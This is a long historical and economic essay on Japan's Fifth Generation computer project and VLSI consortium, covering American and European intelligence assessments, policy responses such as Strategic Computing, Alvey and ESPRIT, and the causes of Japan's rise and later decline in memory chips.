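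When McCarthy visited ICOT, he asked who was working on common sense, meaning the everyday knowledge and reasoning that people use without thinking, and was told that no one was. He thought the subject probably didn't suit engineers on three-year loans from computer companies, so he saw little chance of ICOT reaching this goal on time. Common sense was his own field, so he may have noticed its absence sooner than others would. Still, both halves of his forecast turned out to be right, and he based them on things that any well-informed visitor could have found out in 1983.

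McCarthy also objected that Western writers described the project as a battle to the death that only one country's computer industry could survive, when its staff of about 40 researchers was a tiny part of Japan's computer effort. He thought journalists had grown tired of the energy crisis and were ready for a new alarm, and that Western computer scientists were using the project to spur on their governments. In his account, many people, including many Japanese, felt that Japan had relied too much on imported science, and the project was one attempt to change that. He also listed technological independence among the reasons, so his account included some self-interest.

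Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT and a well-known critic of AI, made a similar forecast in The New York Review of Books the same year. He expected remarkable hardware from Japan but "nothing radically in advance of American designs". His main reason was the field's record. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of its founders, had written that machines could already think, learn and create, and would soon handle as wide a range of problems as people could. Weizenbaum saw no reason to trust the new promises more. He was scathing about the book, though he and Feigenbaum had been friends for over twenty years, according to his later exchange with Feigenbaum and McCorduck.

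Weizenbaum accepted one part of the alarmists' account, that MITI and the major electronics firms were cooperating closely on a huge effort. He could be wrong about that and still right about the outcome, because his forecast depended on how hard the problem was, and even a perfectly united consortium would have faced the same problem.

The linguist J. Marshall Unger gave a very different explanation in *The Fifth Generation Fallacy* (1987), arguing that the West had misread Japan's interest in AI. Written Japanese combines phonetic signs with kanji, a large set of characters borrowed from Chinese. Kanji were then awkward to type, store and print, which made office computers expensive to use. Unger thought Japanese researchers cared more about this problem than about economic superiority. A computer that understood ordinary language would let people keep their writing system and still benefit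 from automation.

Unger thought the hope was misguided. In the book's third chapter, he wrote that Japanese speakers could learn to transcribe their language in roman letters within hours, and that using those letters wherever kanji were not really needed would cost almost nothing. He blamed postwar schooling for the widespread belief that kanji were indispensable. His theory fits the promises of 1981, which emphasized speech, translation and machines that untrained people could use, much better than it fits ICOT's actual work. MITI dropped machine translation and most of the pattern recognition early on, and a parallel language like KL1 did nothing to make kanji easier to type.

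One important cause of the failure, competition from cheap workstations, was hard to foresee. Many American AI researchers also believed that AI needed special computers, and in the early 1980s companies such as Symbolics made good profits from them. Workstations ruined that business only a few years later. McCarthy's review doesn't mention the danger. An observer in 1983 could reasonably have expected ICOT's machines to find some buyers, while doubting that they would transform the world economy.

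### Where the readings disagree

The rival accounts disagree partly about intentions, and the surviving evidence may never settle that. They also disagree on four factual questions.

**How much the firms shared.** Saxonhouse says that only 8 to 12% of the patents from the VLSI joint laboratory came from people at different companies working together. Sakakibara's figure for the consortium's patent applications is also low, at 16%. These figures leave out whatever the engineers learned from each other informally. Saxonhouse also says that Toshiba, Hitachi and Fujitsu each got the project to pay for a separate company laboratory for electron-beam machines. Tarui and Okuyama place all three teams in the joint laboratory, but most of each team came from a single company, so the two accounts differ less than they seem to.

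Pooling may not have caused the success in memory chips. Saxonhouse grants only that the earlier consortia were "associated with, if not absolutely necessary for" good results. Ray calls the VLSI project a "balanced subsidy" to rival firms. The firms did most of the commercially useful work separately, so each could benefit without giving away its secrets, and none could risk staying out while its competitors took the money. On this view, MITI might have done nearly as well by dividing the money among the five firms. Showing that pooling mattered would require a result that the firms could not have reached separately. The best candidates are the work on silicon wafers and the new machines from suppliers such as Nikon, because all five firms could use them.

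Gresser expected firms that controlled chips to gain power over everything containing them. Saxonhouse thought American innovation was moving the computer industry towards smaller, easier-to-use machines, and that Japanese firms had seen this and wanted MITI's help with personal computers instead. Callon describes TRON as a project to loosen Intel's and Microsoft's hold on personal computers, which would have been unnecessary if strength in memory chips had been enough to do so.

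People who believe there was a Japanese bid can argue that it failed because other countries responded in time, so its failure doesn't show that the alarm was mistaken. This is hard to believe for the Fifth Generation. The workstations that overtook ICOT's machines came from Apollo and Sun, American companies selling to ordinary customers, and no foreign government made the Japanese firms refuse to fund the project. Memory chips are a harder case, because Japanese firms did take the lead and the United States did act against them.

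## What governments and intelligence agencies concluded, and what they funded in reply

American officials began to consider a response to Japan's computer projects in December 1982, when George Keyworth, President Reagan's science adviser, set up a panel on supercomputers. Its members came from the Departments of Defense and Energy, NASA, the weather agency NOAA, the National Science Foundation and the staff who coordinated the intelligence agencies. Declassified papers from early 1983 show the members disagreed about how much Japan mattered and what the government should do.

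### A panel without a consensus

The panel met on 24 January 1983. Two days later, a staff member reported in the Intelligence Community Staff's *Supercomputers* (1983) that opinions had differed too much for consensus. The staff member saw no strong commitment to government involvement in the next supercomputer or to a concentrated reaction to Japan.

The staff then sent seven questions to the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes. Most were practical, such as whether the agency owned a supercomputer and whether it had found an American supplier for the next one. The last was how likely the Japanese were to succeed.

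The staff sent out twenty charts on Japan's plans with their questions. Some came from Los Alamos, and several took their figures from computer magazines. One listed a ten-year target for machine translation, with a vocabulary of 100,000 words and 90% accuracy, although the Japanese planners dropped machine translation early on. The staff also asked about a "fifth generation supercomputer", which mixed up ICOT's work with MITI's separate project on scientific computers. The difference mattered because an agency could badly need the fast arithmetic of scientific computers and have no use for the logical inference ICOT was working on.

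In *Supercomputers*, a covering memo of 7 February 1983, a CIA official wrote that the agency was not sure it needed a supercomputer at all. In its answers to the seven questions, the CIA added that it owned none, had no firm plans to buy one, and had users who were mostly interested in fast arithmetic. It worried mainly about having to buy from abroad, presumably from Japan. Its security rules generally excluded foreign computers, because officials thought these would make the agency easier for a hostile intelligence service to manipulate. The CIA therefore had a reason to keep American suppliers in business, whatever Japan was trying to do.

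The CIA's Office of Global Issues answered the question about Japan's prospects in an attachment. The agency has withheld the 26 pages that follow the office's covering note, so the released papers do not show what the office forecast. In the note, the office also promised a longer study of Japanese supercomputers, covering marketing plans and the effect on American interests, with a draft due within a few months. That study does not seem to be public either, so we cannot tell whether the CIA misread the Fifth Generation project in 1983.

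### What each agency wanted

A second set of papers, the Intelligence Community Staff's *Supercomputers* (March 1983), contains the other agencies' replies. The Department of Energy was the most worried. Its laboratories had 36% of the country's supercomputers and used them for work that included designing nuclear weapons. The department wanted machines 200 times as fast by 1989, while Japan was aiming for 100 times by 1990.

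The department had a sound economic argument for government help. It estimated that developing a new generation of supercomputers would cost $50 million to $100 million, while the entire world market was worth about $100 million a year. The big American computer makers had mostly stayed out of this market, and the department doubted that small firms such as Cray could keep up with subsidised foreign rivals. It proposed paying five or six firms for designs, backing perhaps three prototypes, and then guaranteeing to buy about two machines from each successful firm.

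NASA, NOAA and the National Science Foundation each saw in Japan's plans a reason for something they would have wanted anyway. NASA wanted government laboratories to be the first users of new machines, and it wanted to relax export controls because a ban on selling American supercomputers abroad left those sales to foreign makers. NOAA was less sure that Japanese competition was bad. It asked whether buying only American machines would slow innovation and raise prices, and it complained that federal agencies took four or five years to buy a supercomputer. The National Science Foundation asked for more research and training in universities.

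Robert Cooper, the director of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, disagreed with nearly everyone. He wrote that the Japanese could take the entire supercomputer market without affecting defence research at all, and he gave his reasons at some length. The military hardly used supercomputers, apart from the weapons designers and the intelligence agencies. Defence laboratories could not justify spending tens of millions of dollars on one, federal rules made computers hard to buy, and low government pay had driven out many of the people who could have programmed them. The intelligence staff told the Director of Central Intelligence that they could not support or explain Cooper's views.

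By March, the White House official running the panel thought a modest position was emerging, in which the government would buy new machines, test prototypes, and pay for research and training. The intelligence staff wanted to go further. They drafted what they called forceful recommendations for the government to stimulate, guide and partly fund the industry, although in January they had found little interest in acting. The agencies' replies contain little new evidence about Japanese progress that could explain the change, but censors removed several pages from the briefing's section on Japan.

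The briefing also included a partial inventory of 61 supercomputers in use or on order. All were American, and only two were for Japan. Officials worried that Japan might gain a lead, though it had hardly entered the market.

Two years later, Americans still found it hard to discuss the two Japanese projects separately. Miller (1985), in *Fifth Generation Super Computers*, deliberately treated them together, though he noted that the Japanese had not. He reported that many experts thought Japan could leapfrog the American industry and dominate the most advanced part of the market. He took MITI seriously partly because of the VLSI consortium. He credited it with winning Japanese firms a respectable share of the world computer market, which was a large claim for a project on chip manufacturing.

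### The CIA looks at the telephone company

Most foreign observers were watching MITI, but the CIA's analysts were studying NTT, the state telephone monopoly. *Nippon Telegraph and Telephone*, a secret CIA paper from January 1984, concluded that NTT had played the leading government role in developing Japan's advanced electronics, and that the firms gained more from NTT than from MITI's research subsidies.

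NTT could not legally manufacture anything, so it developed products with a small group of suppliers and then bought the results. The process usually went like this:

1. NTT's four laboratories worked out the basic technology.
2. NTT's engineers built and tested prototypes, usually together with the supplier firms.
3. The firms turned the prototypes into products that met NTT's specifications.
4. NTT chose which models to buy and let the firms use its patents. It gave each firm a share of the order that matched its share of the joint research.

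A supplier to NTT thus had a customer before it built a factory. It could learn to make a new chip by filling NTT's orders, recover much of its research cost from the price NTT paid, and then sell the chip cheaply elsewhere. NTT spent about $3 billion a year on equipment, more than 97% of it with Japanese companies. In early 1983 it began buying 256K memory chips from the three companies that had developed them with NTT.

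The analysts also explained why the firms preferred NTT to MITI. NTT didn't force them to share information with each other, so each could develop its own product. It also had strong laboratories and, unlike MITI, bought what the firms made. NTT and MITI had an uneasy relationship, and the secrecy of NTT's laboratories hindered cooperation with MITI's Electrotechnical Laboratory.

This describes the Japanese electronics industry much better than the popular picture of a single ministry directing united firms. It also weakens the case that the VLSI consortium won the memory-chip market for Japan. Citing press reports, the analysts wrote that MITI's programme had put more effort into logic chips, which do the computing, while NTT's had put more into memory. They said NTT's work on the 64K chip had contributed to the success of Japanese firms in that market, where those firms held 70% of world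 sales in late 1981. Oki had no part in either programme, but according to Japanese press reports, NTT gave it the 64K technology.

The CIA was not neutral about NTT. The United States was negotiating with Japan to open the company's purchasing to American firms, which supplied only about 1% of what it bought, so the agency's analysts were likely to look for effects of closed purchasing and find them. But they said it was too early to tell whether NTT's coming move towards private ownership would help or hurt Japanese firms.

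### Chips as a military problem

By the mid-1980s Japanese firms had taken most of the market for memory chips, and officials' concern shifted from supercomputers to the chips inside them. In December 1985 the Pentagon asked the Defense Science Board, its outside advisers, how far American forces depended on foreign chips. A task force under Norman Augustine spent about ten months on the question and heard more than 50 presentations.

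The Defense Science Board (1987) found that dependence on foreign chips was modest at the time. In one survey of ten Air Force space systems, about 3% of chip types were foreign, though a few of those were critical. A study of one air-to-air missile found 16 foreign components, and losing them would have stopped production for up to 18 months. All the memory chips in Cray's supercomputers were Japanese.

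The board was much more worried about the 1990s, and it set out its reasoning as a chain:

- American forces rely on better technology to make up for smaller numbers.
- Electronics adds more to their strength than any other technology, and electronics depends on chips.
- To lead in chips, a country has to make them in very large quantities.
- Only the commercial market is big enough to support that, since the military bought less than a tenth of the chips.
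- American firms were losing the commercial market, so the technology would move abroad, and American forces would come to depend on it.

The American share of the commercial market, meaning chips sold to other firms, had fallen from almost 60% in 1975 to an estimated 45% or less in 1986, while Japan's had risen from 20% to slightly more than the American share. In DRAM, the American share had dropped from nearly 100% to under 5%. These figures excluded the many chips that American companies such as IBM made for their own use. When the board included them, the United States still had 50% of world production, against Japan's 39%.

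The weakest part of the argument was the claim that leadership in mass-producing memory would bring leadership in all chips. The board itself reported that American firms were still ahead in software and in microprocessors and custom chips, which depended more on clever design, though it thought the lead in chips was shrinking. It nevertheless concluded that dominating chips would be "a mere step along the strategic way" to dominating the world information market, and called this perhaps its most ominous finding. Eight years later, the Los Angeles Times (1995) quoted the forecast in an article that described Intel, an American microprocessor maker, as by far the world's largest chipmaker.

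The board was more careful about Japan's motives. It described Japan as a strong and essential ally whose economic interests sometimes differed from America's. It thought Japanese firms had probably been dumping chips (selling them below cost), but doubted that this was the main cause of the American decline. It put more weight on long-term investment and on a goal that government, industry and universities had pursued together. The board called this a sound business decision that the United States could have made too. It warned about dependence on a supplier and did not suggest that Japan was seeking military power.

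Press coverage was more dramatic. Tech Monitor, summarising a New York Times investigation, quoted a CIA assessment that the American chip industry "fundamentally cannot compete in its present form". The phrase "in its present form" left open whether the industry could recover by changing, as it later did. Tech Monitor also reported that 93 of the 3,000 custom chips in the Pentagon's space programme came from foreign companies and were available nowhere else. This is the same 3% that the board had called modest. A better reason for concern was that 171 of 195 custom chips used by the NSA needed ceramic packages from one Japanese company, Kyocera, which had once discontinued a crucial package without notice.

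### Fujitsu's bid for Fairchild

While the board was finishing its work, the government had to decide how to act on these fears. On 23 October 1986 Fujitsu announced that it would buy Fairchild Semiconductor for $200 million. Fairchild had been the world's largest chipmaker twenty years earlier, and its former employees had founded many Silicon Valley companies. It was now losing money, and its French-controlled owner, Schlumberger, wanted to sell it.

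According to the Los Angeles Times' *The Fairchild Deal*, some officials saw the bid for Fairchild as part of a Japanese master plan to take over the American information industry. The history of the bid doesn't support this, because Fairchild's chief executive, Donald Brooks, had started the talks himself. He feared that Schlumberger would close the company or break it up.

The US government's committee on foreign investment reviewed Fujitsu's bid for Fairchild. It had never opposed a foreign purchase, and this was the only one it investigated in 1986. Treasury, State and most of the government's economists wanted to allow the sale. The Commerce Department and the trade negotiators wanted to stop it, partly because they thought Japan was already breaking the chip trade agreement it had signed that year. The Pentagon was split. Stephen Bryen, a deputy undersecretary, thought the United States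 could lose its chip industry. Richard Armitage, an assistant secretary, thought Fujitsu would bring Fairchild technology that American forces could use.

The strongest security argument again concerned Cray. Fujitsu and Fairchild both supplied the very fast chips Cray needed, so the sale would have left it with one fewer competing supplier, and the NSA shared Cray's concern that Fujitsu might hold back its best chips. The other security arguments were weak. Defence contractors accounted for 35% to 45% of Fairchild's sales, but none relied solely on Fairchild for any technology, and the company did no classified work directly. One official called the security issue a red herring. Nobody had objected when Schlumberger, also foreign-controlled, bought Fairchild in 1979.

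Opponents used the Justice Department's antitrust review to delay Fairchild's sale to Fujitsu, though one later admitted he didn't think there had ever been an antitrust problem. In February 1987 the committee, unable to agree, sent the case to the Cabinet without a recommendation. Commerce Secretary Malcolm Baldrige then attacked the sale in front of reporters, and Fujitsu withdrew five days later. National Semiconductor bought Fairchild for about half what Fujitsu had offered. National's president, Charles Sporck, had criticized the sale to Fujitsu and had been warning about Japan since 1978.

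Even at the height of the alarm, government officials with the same information disagreed about whether a Japanese owner was a threat, and their views mostly followed their departments' responsibilities.

### Did Japan cause Strategic Computing?

The largest American programme started in reply was DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative, announced in 1983. It funded research on chips, parallel computers and AI, and tied that research to three military goals: a self-driving vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle.

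Cooper, who had been unconcerned about Japanese supercomputers in February 1983, was now promoting an American programme. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because he had dismissed only the market for machines that do fast arithmetic. In its official reply to the White House panel, DARPA said that the military would need a new kind of computer for AI that industry did not yet know how to build. The agency had its own reasons for wanting such a programme before the panel had agreed on anything.

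Japan probably did affect the timing. In his letter to the panel, Cooper wrote that little was planned before fiscal 1984 and that the ideas behind new programmes would not be clear until fiscal 1985, which began in October 1984. DARPA published its plan a year before that. The obvious explanation is that the alarm of 1983 made Congress willing to pay, and DARPA acted while the money was available. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), the standard history of the programme, casts Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, as its visionary and Cooper as its salesman. This fits the view that Japan was more useful for selling the programme than for designing it.

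Roland and Shiman report that DARPA spent an extra $1 billion between 1983 and 1993. The programme produced useful technology but never came close to the thinking machines it had aimed for. Its self-driving vehicle could follow a road slowly, and DARPA ended work on it in the late 1980s. ICOT and DARPA both missed their most ambitious goals for AI, even though ICOT had concentrated on logic programming and DARPA had funded many approaches.

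### Copying the consortium

DARPA mostly gave contracts to separate companies and universities, as it always had. Other Western programmes borrowed the method they thought had worked for Japan and brought rival firms into joint research. Ray cites a count of some 20 national programmes that followed the Fifth Generation announcement, and says governments used it widely to justify more intervention. The main replies looked like this:

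| Programme | Period | Cost | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic Computing (US) | 1983–93 | about $1 billion | contracts with firms and universities |
| MCC (US) | from 1983 | paid mainly by its member firms | one joint research company |
| Alvey (UK) | 1983–88 | £350 million, of which £200 million from the state | projects shared by firms and universities |
| ESPRIT, first phase (Europe) | 1984–88 | 1.5 billion ECU, half from the European Community | projects shared across borders |

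(The ECU was the Community's unit of account, which the euro later replaced.) The Fifth Generation project cost about 54 billion yen, or perhaps $350 million at the exchange rates of the time, so each of the three public programmes set up in response was larger. They covered more subjects than ICOT, including chips and ordinary software, but the comparison still suggests that governments were reacting to what they imagined Japan was doing rather than to what it was spending.

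MCC, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, was the closest American imitation. A group of computer and chip companies set it up in Austin, Texas, under Bobby Ray Inman, a retired admiral who had been director of the NSA and deputy director of the CIA. IBM did not join. One of MCC's projects, Cyc, was an attempt to write down common-sense knowledge, which McCarthy had found nobody working on at ICOT. Cyc became a separate company in the 1990s. MCC as a whole made little difference to its members' success, and they voted in 2000 to close it.

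MCC's founders had worried that joint research by competitors might be illegal. American antitrust law let a company harmed by an illegal agreement claim three times its losses, which deterred many firms. The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 reduced this risk. It required courts to weigh the benefits of a joint research venture against any harm to competition, and it limited claims to actual losses if the firms had notified the government of the venture in advance. Ray thinks the law changed mainly because of pressure from private ventures, and that the change opened the way for later consortia with federal money. In 1987, the Defense Science Board's main recommendation was to create a joint chipmaking institute, partly on the Japanese model, with $200 million a year from the Pentagon for five years. This helped lead to the Sematech consortium.

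### Alvey and ESPRIT

Britain responded with the Alvey Programme, named after John Alvey, the British Telecom engineer who chaired the committee that proposed it. The programme paid half of companies' research costs if they worked with other companies or universities. This approach was partly British in origin, since MITI had taken the idea of research associations from Britain. The British associations had never had much prestige. Ray quotes the director of one in the 1960s, who thought it was run poorly but was surprised that it could be run at all.

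Ray helped to evaluate Alvey, and the evaluators found that it met its main technical targets, broadened British research and created lasting contacts between companies and universities. But it failed in its larger aim, to make British firms more competitive. Their market shares fell while the programme ran, and several large firms came partly or wholly under foreign ownership. In 1990 Fujitsu itself bought 80% of ICL, Britain's main computer maker.

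These trends had many causes, and British firms might have done even worse without Alvey. But Ray convincingly explains why the programme could not do what people believed MITI's projects had done. Alvey's designers assumed that companies would create knowledge together, away from the market. Britain had copied the cooperation that foreigners admired in MITI's earlier projects, though it had been only a small part of them.

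The European Community's programme, ESPRIT, also paid European companies to work with firms and universities in other European countries, which they had seldom done. Treleaven, a computer scientist at University College London, traces both ESPRIT and Alvey to the Tokyo conference of October 1981. He says the government delegations there concluded that Japan had a fundamentally better way of organising industrial research, and that the Fifth Generation project could make the country the world leader in computers.

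The first conclusion was doubtful and the second was wrong, but Treleaven thinks the response did Europe much good. Before 1981, he writes, companies often knew little about new ideas, while universities did very pure research and looked to the United States for a lead. Ten years later, European governments usually funded technology through joint research. His own university was working more closely with Philips of the Netherlands, Siemens of Germany and Thomson of France than with any British company.

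Treleaven judged the Fifth Generation project a major success largely on these grounds. He was writing for ICOT's own evaluation, and university researchers like him had gained from the new money. He offers no evidence that European computer firms became stronger, and Alvey's results suggest that British ones did not. But he has proved right about how research was organised. The European Union still funds much of its research through teams of companies and universities from several countries.

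## Whether pooling won Japan the memory-chip market, and why the lead did not spread

The alarm in Washington was partly justified. In about ten years Japanese firms went from a minor position in memory chips to almost complete control of the open market, and they passed the United States in chips overall. But they never led in microprocessors, packaged software or personal computers, and by the early 1990s American firms had caught up again in chips. Pooled research may explain some of Japan's rise, but there are several competing explanations.

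### How far ahead Japan got

Langlois and Steinmueller, in *The Evolution of Competitive Advantage in the Worldwide Semiconductor Industry, 1947-1996*, give the highest share that American and Japanese firms reached in each generation of DRAM:

| Highest share (%) | 1K | 4K | 16K | 64K | 256K | 1M | 4M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 5 | 17 | 41 | 71 | 92 | 96 | 98 |
| United States | 95 | 83 | 59 | 29 | 8 | 4 | 2 |

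The last columns probably overstate Japan's position. Each column adds up to 100%, so the figures seem to compare only these two countries, although Korean firms also sold 1M and 4M chips. The figures also leave out the memory that IBM made for its own computers. The trend is still clear. By 1986, seven of the nine American companies that sold DRAM to other firms had left the business. The two that stayed were Texas Instruments, which made its DRAM in Japan, and Micron, which made it in Idaho.

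The shift in chips of all kinds was smaller but still large. In 1978 American firms had 74% of world sales of integrated circuits and Japanese firms had 20%. In 1989 the Americans had 45% and the Japanese 47%. These figures include chips that companies made for themselves. Excluding those made by American companies, Japan led by 54% to 38% in 1989. Charles Sporck's warning in 1978 that his industry would surrender to Japan within ten or twelve years was therefore right about memory and nearly right about chips in general. But by 1992 the United States was slightly ahead again, and by the end of the decade Japan's share had fallen to around 30%.

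### What put Japanese firms ahead

The timing limits how much of Japan's success in memory chips can be credited to the VLSI consortium. Japan's first big gains came with the 16K chip, which its firms had begun developing in 1974. The consortium's laboratories did not start work until the second half of 1976, and they were aiming at a 1M chip. A recession delayed American investment in 16K production, and the three leading makers then ran into unexpected manufacturing problems. By the middle of 1979, Japanese firms had 42% of the 16K market.

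Japanese firms took the lead with the next generation, the 64K chip, helped by their caution. According to Langlois and Steinmueller, they chose a conservative design that they could make by scaling up familiar processes. American firms insisted on radically new designs and processes, and Intel, Mostek and National Semiconductor all had trouble producing their chips. The consortium may have helped Japanese firms a little with the 64K chip, but NTT's programme was the one aimed directly at it. The consortium's work on lithography and silicon probably mattered more for the 256K and 1M chips, when Japanese firms were already ahead.

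A company could also make progress without joining the consortium. Langlois and Steinmueller report that it first aimed for a 256K chip, then hastily raised its target to 1M when Matsushita, which was not part of the project, announced a chip that already met the original target. Okuyama writes that MITI wanted 1M from the start, so the story about raising the target may be wrong. Announcing a chip is also much easier than making millions of them. But if Matsushita had got that far alone, the other firms could probably have done so too.

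Japanese firms also made better chips and wasted fewer. In the early 1980s, the defect rate for Japanese memory chips was probably between a tenth and a half of the American rate. In 1986 about 75% of the chips made in Japanese factories were usable, compared with 60% in American ones. That difference matters a great deal for a standardised product. If two factories spend the same on each batch, but one gets 75 good chips and the other gets 60, the first can break even at a price a fifth lower.

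The consortium may deserve some credit for this, because flatter wafers and better machines reduce defects. But much of the improvement came from how the Japanese firms ran their factories. When American firms tried to catch up in the second half of the 1980s, they copied Japanese practices such as preventive maintenance and constant monitoring of production. These were part of the detailed manufacturing know-how that the Japanese firms had kept out of the joint laboratory.

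Japan's diversified electronics companies could also keep investing in chips during a slump by moving money from their other businesses. The American specialists, with thin profits and few reserves, cut investment and laid off workers in each recession, and then had too few factories when demand came back. Investing through slumps was especially useful in DRAM, since customers would buy from whoever had working chips to sell.

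Japan's home market helped its chipmakers in two ways. Until the mid-1970s the government kept American firms from building chip factories in Japan, as they had done across Europe, and by the time it relaxed these rules, Japanese firms were almost ready to compete. Demand at home also gave Japanese firms experience in making CMOS, a type of circuit that pairs two kinds of transistor so that it draws very little current when idle. In the early 1970s nearly half the integrated circuits sold in Japan went into desktop calculators, and makers of portable ones wanted chips that used little power. American firms preferred NMOS, a simpler type that was cheaper at first. By 1983 or 1984 CMOS had become cheaper, and it was soon used almost everywhere. Neither MITI nor the consortium had planned the move to CMOS.

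American firms complained most loudly about dumping. The strong version of the charge was that Japanese firms sold at a loss to drive out competitors and meant to raise prices afterwards. This is hard to distinguish from the industry's usual practice of basing prices on expected later costs, which Texas Instruments had pioneered in the 1960s. Such a plan would also have worked only if new competitors stayed out once prices rose, and Korean firms came in. Low prices helped drive American firms out of DRAM, but this doesn't show that the Japanese firms had agreed on a plan to do it.

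The explanations overlap, and nobody has measured their effects separately. I think the consortium sped up a rise that was already under way, mostly through the equipment makers, and that Japanese firms would probably have taken the lead in DRAM without it. I am less sure they would have done so without their size, patient finance, good factories and protected home market.

Another attempt at pooling supports this view. In the 1980s Siemens and Philips, the largest electronics firms in Germany and the Netherlands, started a joint memory-chip project that cost 5 billion marks, several times what the VLSI consortium had spent. The project produced one commercial product, and the firms then lost most of the market for it.

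Japan had tried pooling much more completely in aircraft. Shimamoto describes how the government and six manufacturers set up a single company in 1959 to design, build and sell a small airliner, the YS-11. The manufacturers made the parts and received their costs plus a profit, so they had little reason to save money. Because they all shared one design, they also had no reason to find out what airlines wanted. The company did not open a sales department, with ten employees, until February 1963, six months after the plane first flew. It lost 14.5 billion yen in fiscal 1970 alone. Unlike the aircraft makers, the chip and mainframe firms still had to compete with each other for customers, even though they shared some research.

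### What the statistics add

Case studies can't easily show what firms would have done without a consortium. In *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?* (2002), Branstetter and Sakakibara addressed this question with data on nearly all the government-sponsored consortia that Japan formed between 1980 and 1992, of which about 145 had usable data. (Mariko Sakakibara is not the Sakakibara who interviewed the VLSI consortium's researchers.) Officials at the Japanese patent office identified the patent classes that matched each consortium's goals. The two economists then counted patents in those classes before, during and after each project, for firms that took part and for similar firms that did not.

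The effect of a consortium is hard to measure, mainly because strong firms are more likely to join and governments tend to set up consortia in fields that are already growing. In the simpler version of the analysis, participants took out far more patents than other firms. But they were already about 60% ahead in the year a consortium started, before it could have achieved much, which suggests that a good part of the difference came from which firms had joined. The strictest version adjusts for each firm's usual level of patenting in each field, then compares how participants and other firms changed. It uses American patents because Japanese firms would usually apply abroad only for their better ideas. In this version, taking part raised patenting by about 5%.

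A 5% increase is useful, but it is small next to a market share that more than doubled between 1978 and 1989. The VLSI consortium ended just before the period the study covers, and it may have been better than average. An earlier paper, *Japanese Research Consortia* (Branstetter and Sakakibara, 1997), found that firms that often took part in consortia also spent more on research and got more out of it, partly because they learned from each other. So the evidence supports a real but modest benefit from consortia in general.

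In the simpler version of the analysis, participants' patenting advantage over other firms shrank from about 74% five years after the start to 14% after eight years, then jumped to 86% in the ninth, when most consortia had ended. Until 1990, patents from consortium research often belonged to the consortium rather than to the firm that made the discovery. Branstetter and Sakakibara suspect that firms held back good ideas until the project was over so that they could patent them for themselves. Part of the jump may be due to a change in the sample, since only the consortia formed by 1985 had nine years of data. But the suspicion fits what Tarui saw in the VLSI consortium, where the firms worried above all about giving away their know-how.

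The study also tests what makes a consortium work. Economic theory suggests that firms have more to teach each other when they work on similar technology, and that they gain less from sharing when they sell competing products, because they soon pass any savings on to customers in lower prices. The data clearly support the first prediction and give weaker support to the second. Consortia also did better when their research was more basic. Spending made little measurable difference, although the figures for it are rough.

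By these standards the VLSI joint laboratory was fairly well designed. Its members worked on very similar technology and were fierce rivals, but Tarui kept them to work that was "fundamental and common". The study gives less support to centralisation, the feature that foreigners admired most. In a survey, research managers described some consortia as highly centralised, with a shared laboratory or tight central control, and others as leaving each firm to work mostly on its own premises. Centralisation had no detectable effect on patenting, but the survey covered only some of the consortia and its answers were subjective, so it could have missed a small effect.

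Beason and Weinstein (1993), in *Growth, Economies of Scale, and Targeting in Japan (1955-1990)*, asked more broadly whether the Japanese government had favoured the industries that went on to succeed. They found that a disproportionate amount of help went to slow-growing industries and to those in which larger firms were no more efficient than smaller ones. They found no evidence that this help raised productivity.

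*Growth, Productivity, and Policy Instruments During the Lost Decade* (Pinkovskiy, 2008) describes an earlier study that tested whether the industries Japan's government favoured did better in later years. Because picking a winner means treating it better than other industries, the study measured how far each industry's cheap loans, tax relief, subsidies and trade protection were above or below the national average. Labour and capital moved towards the favoured industries, but productivity gains did not follow. Pinkovskiy, then an undergraduate at Columbia, repeated the analysis for the 1990s without the data on trade protection and again found no reliable link between government support and productivity. Electrical machinery, which includes electronics, grew faster than any other industry he studied but relied less than average on loans from the state development bank.

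These results undermine the idea that MITI had a general talent for choosing winners, which was the first premise in the case for a Japanese bid. They are much weaker evidence about chips, because electrical machinery is a very broad category and a successful programme for a few chipmakers would hardly show up in it. The results may also understate the effect of government help, since industries that receive it because they are in trouble may still do badly on average even if it works.

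### Why American firms recovered

In 1985 the American chip industry was laying off record numbers of workers, and many forecasters expected Japan to take over microprocessors next. They reasoned, plausibly, that DRAM was the product on which firms learned to make smaller circuits, so a country that stopped making it would fall behind in manufacturing every other kind of chip. The Defense Science Board used similar reasoning in its 1987 warning.

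This turned out to be wrong, because firms could get the practice they needed by making any advanced chip in large numbers, not just DRAM. American firms learned CMOS on microprocessors and other kinds of memory. By 1991, 84% of their chips were usable, compared with 93% in Japan, and the gap had narrowed from 15 percentage points to 9. They had also moved into products where the remaining gap mattered less.

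Leaving DRAM helped some of them do this. Intel, which had been making many kinds of chip, now concentrated on microprocessors, the chips that carry out a computer's instructions. Microprocessors are difficult to design, and customers cannot easily switch to a competitor's because their software may not run on it. Intel stopped licensing its designs and brought out new models faster. By 1994 it was the world's largest chipmaker, with sales of $9.85 billion, about $1 billion more than NEC.

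The personal computer made this market enormous. Open-market sales of integrated circuits grew from $41.3 billion in 1988 to $91.5 billion in 1994. Microprocessors and related chips rose from 17% of the total to 26%, which means that sales of them more than tripled:

17% of 41.3 ≈ $7.0 billion

26% of 91.5 ≈ $23.8 billion

Japanese firms had only 29% of this part of the market in 1994. Memory's share of the overall market also rose, from 29% to 35%. Japan's problem was that its firms had missed the fastest-growing product and were losing their lead in memory.

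Langlois and Steinmueller think the shift towards microprocessors was the most important cause of the American recovery. They argue more broadly that chipmakers become good at whatever their nearest customers want. The American military had wanted performance, Japanese calculator makers wanted low power, and NTT wanted large amounts of reliable memory. In the 1990s the best customers were personal computer makers, and most of those were American. Gresser had expected the country that led in chips to go on to lead in computers, but the American lead in computers helped to bring back the lead in chips.

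The American industry's fragmentation, which the MIT Commission still considered excessive in 1989, also began to look like an advantage. More new chip companies started in the mid-1980s than in any earlier period, most of them to design specialised chips. Better design software and more standardised manufacturing then let companies design chips without owning a factory and send the designs to a foundry, which makes chips for other companies. A small firm with a good idea no longer needed the capital that had helped Japanese firms win in DRAM. By 1996 Taiwanese foundries were handling 40% of the output of American chip companies without factories.

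Taiwan's foundries had grown partly out of a state research effort. In the mid-1970s a government-backed organisation there licensed CMOS technology from RCA, an American company that soon left the business. The organisation later helped to start several chip companies. Foreign governments gave far less attention to this effort than to MITI's.

### Why Japan did not follow

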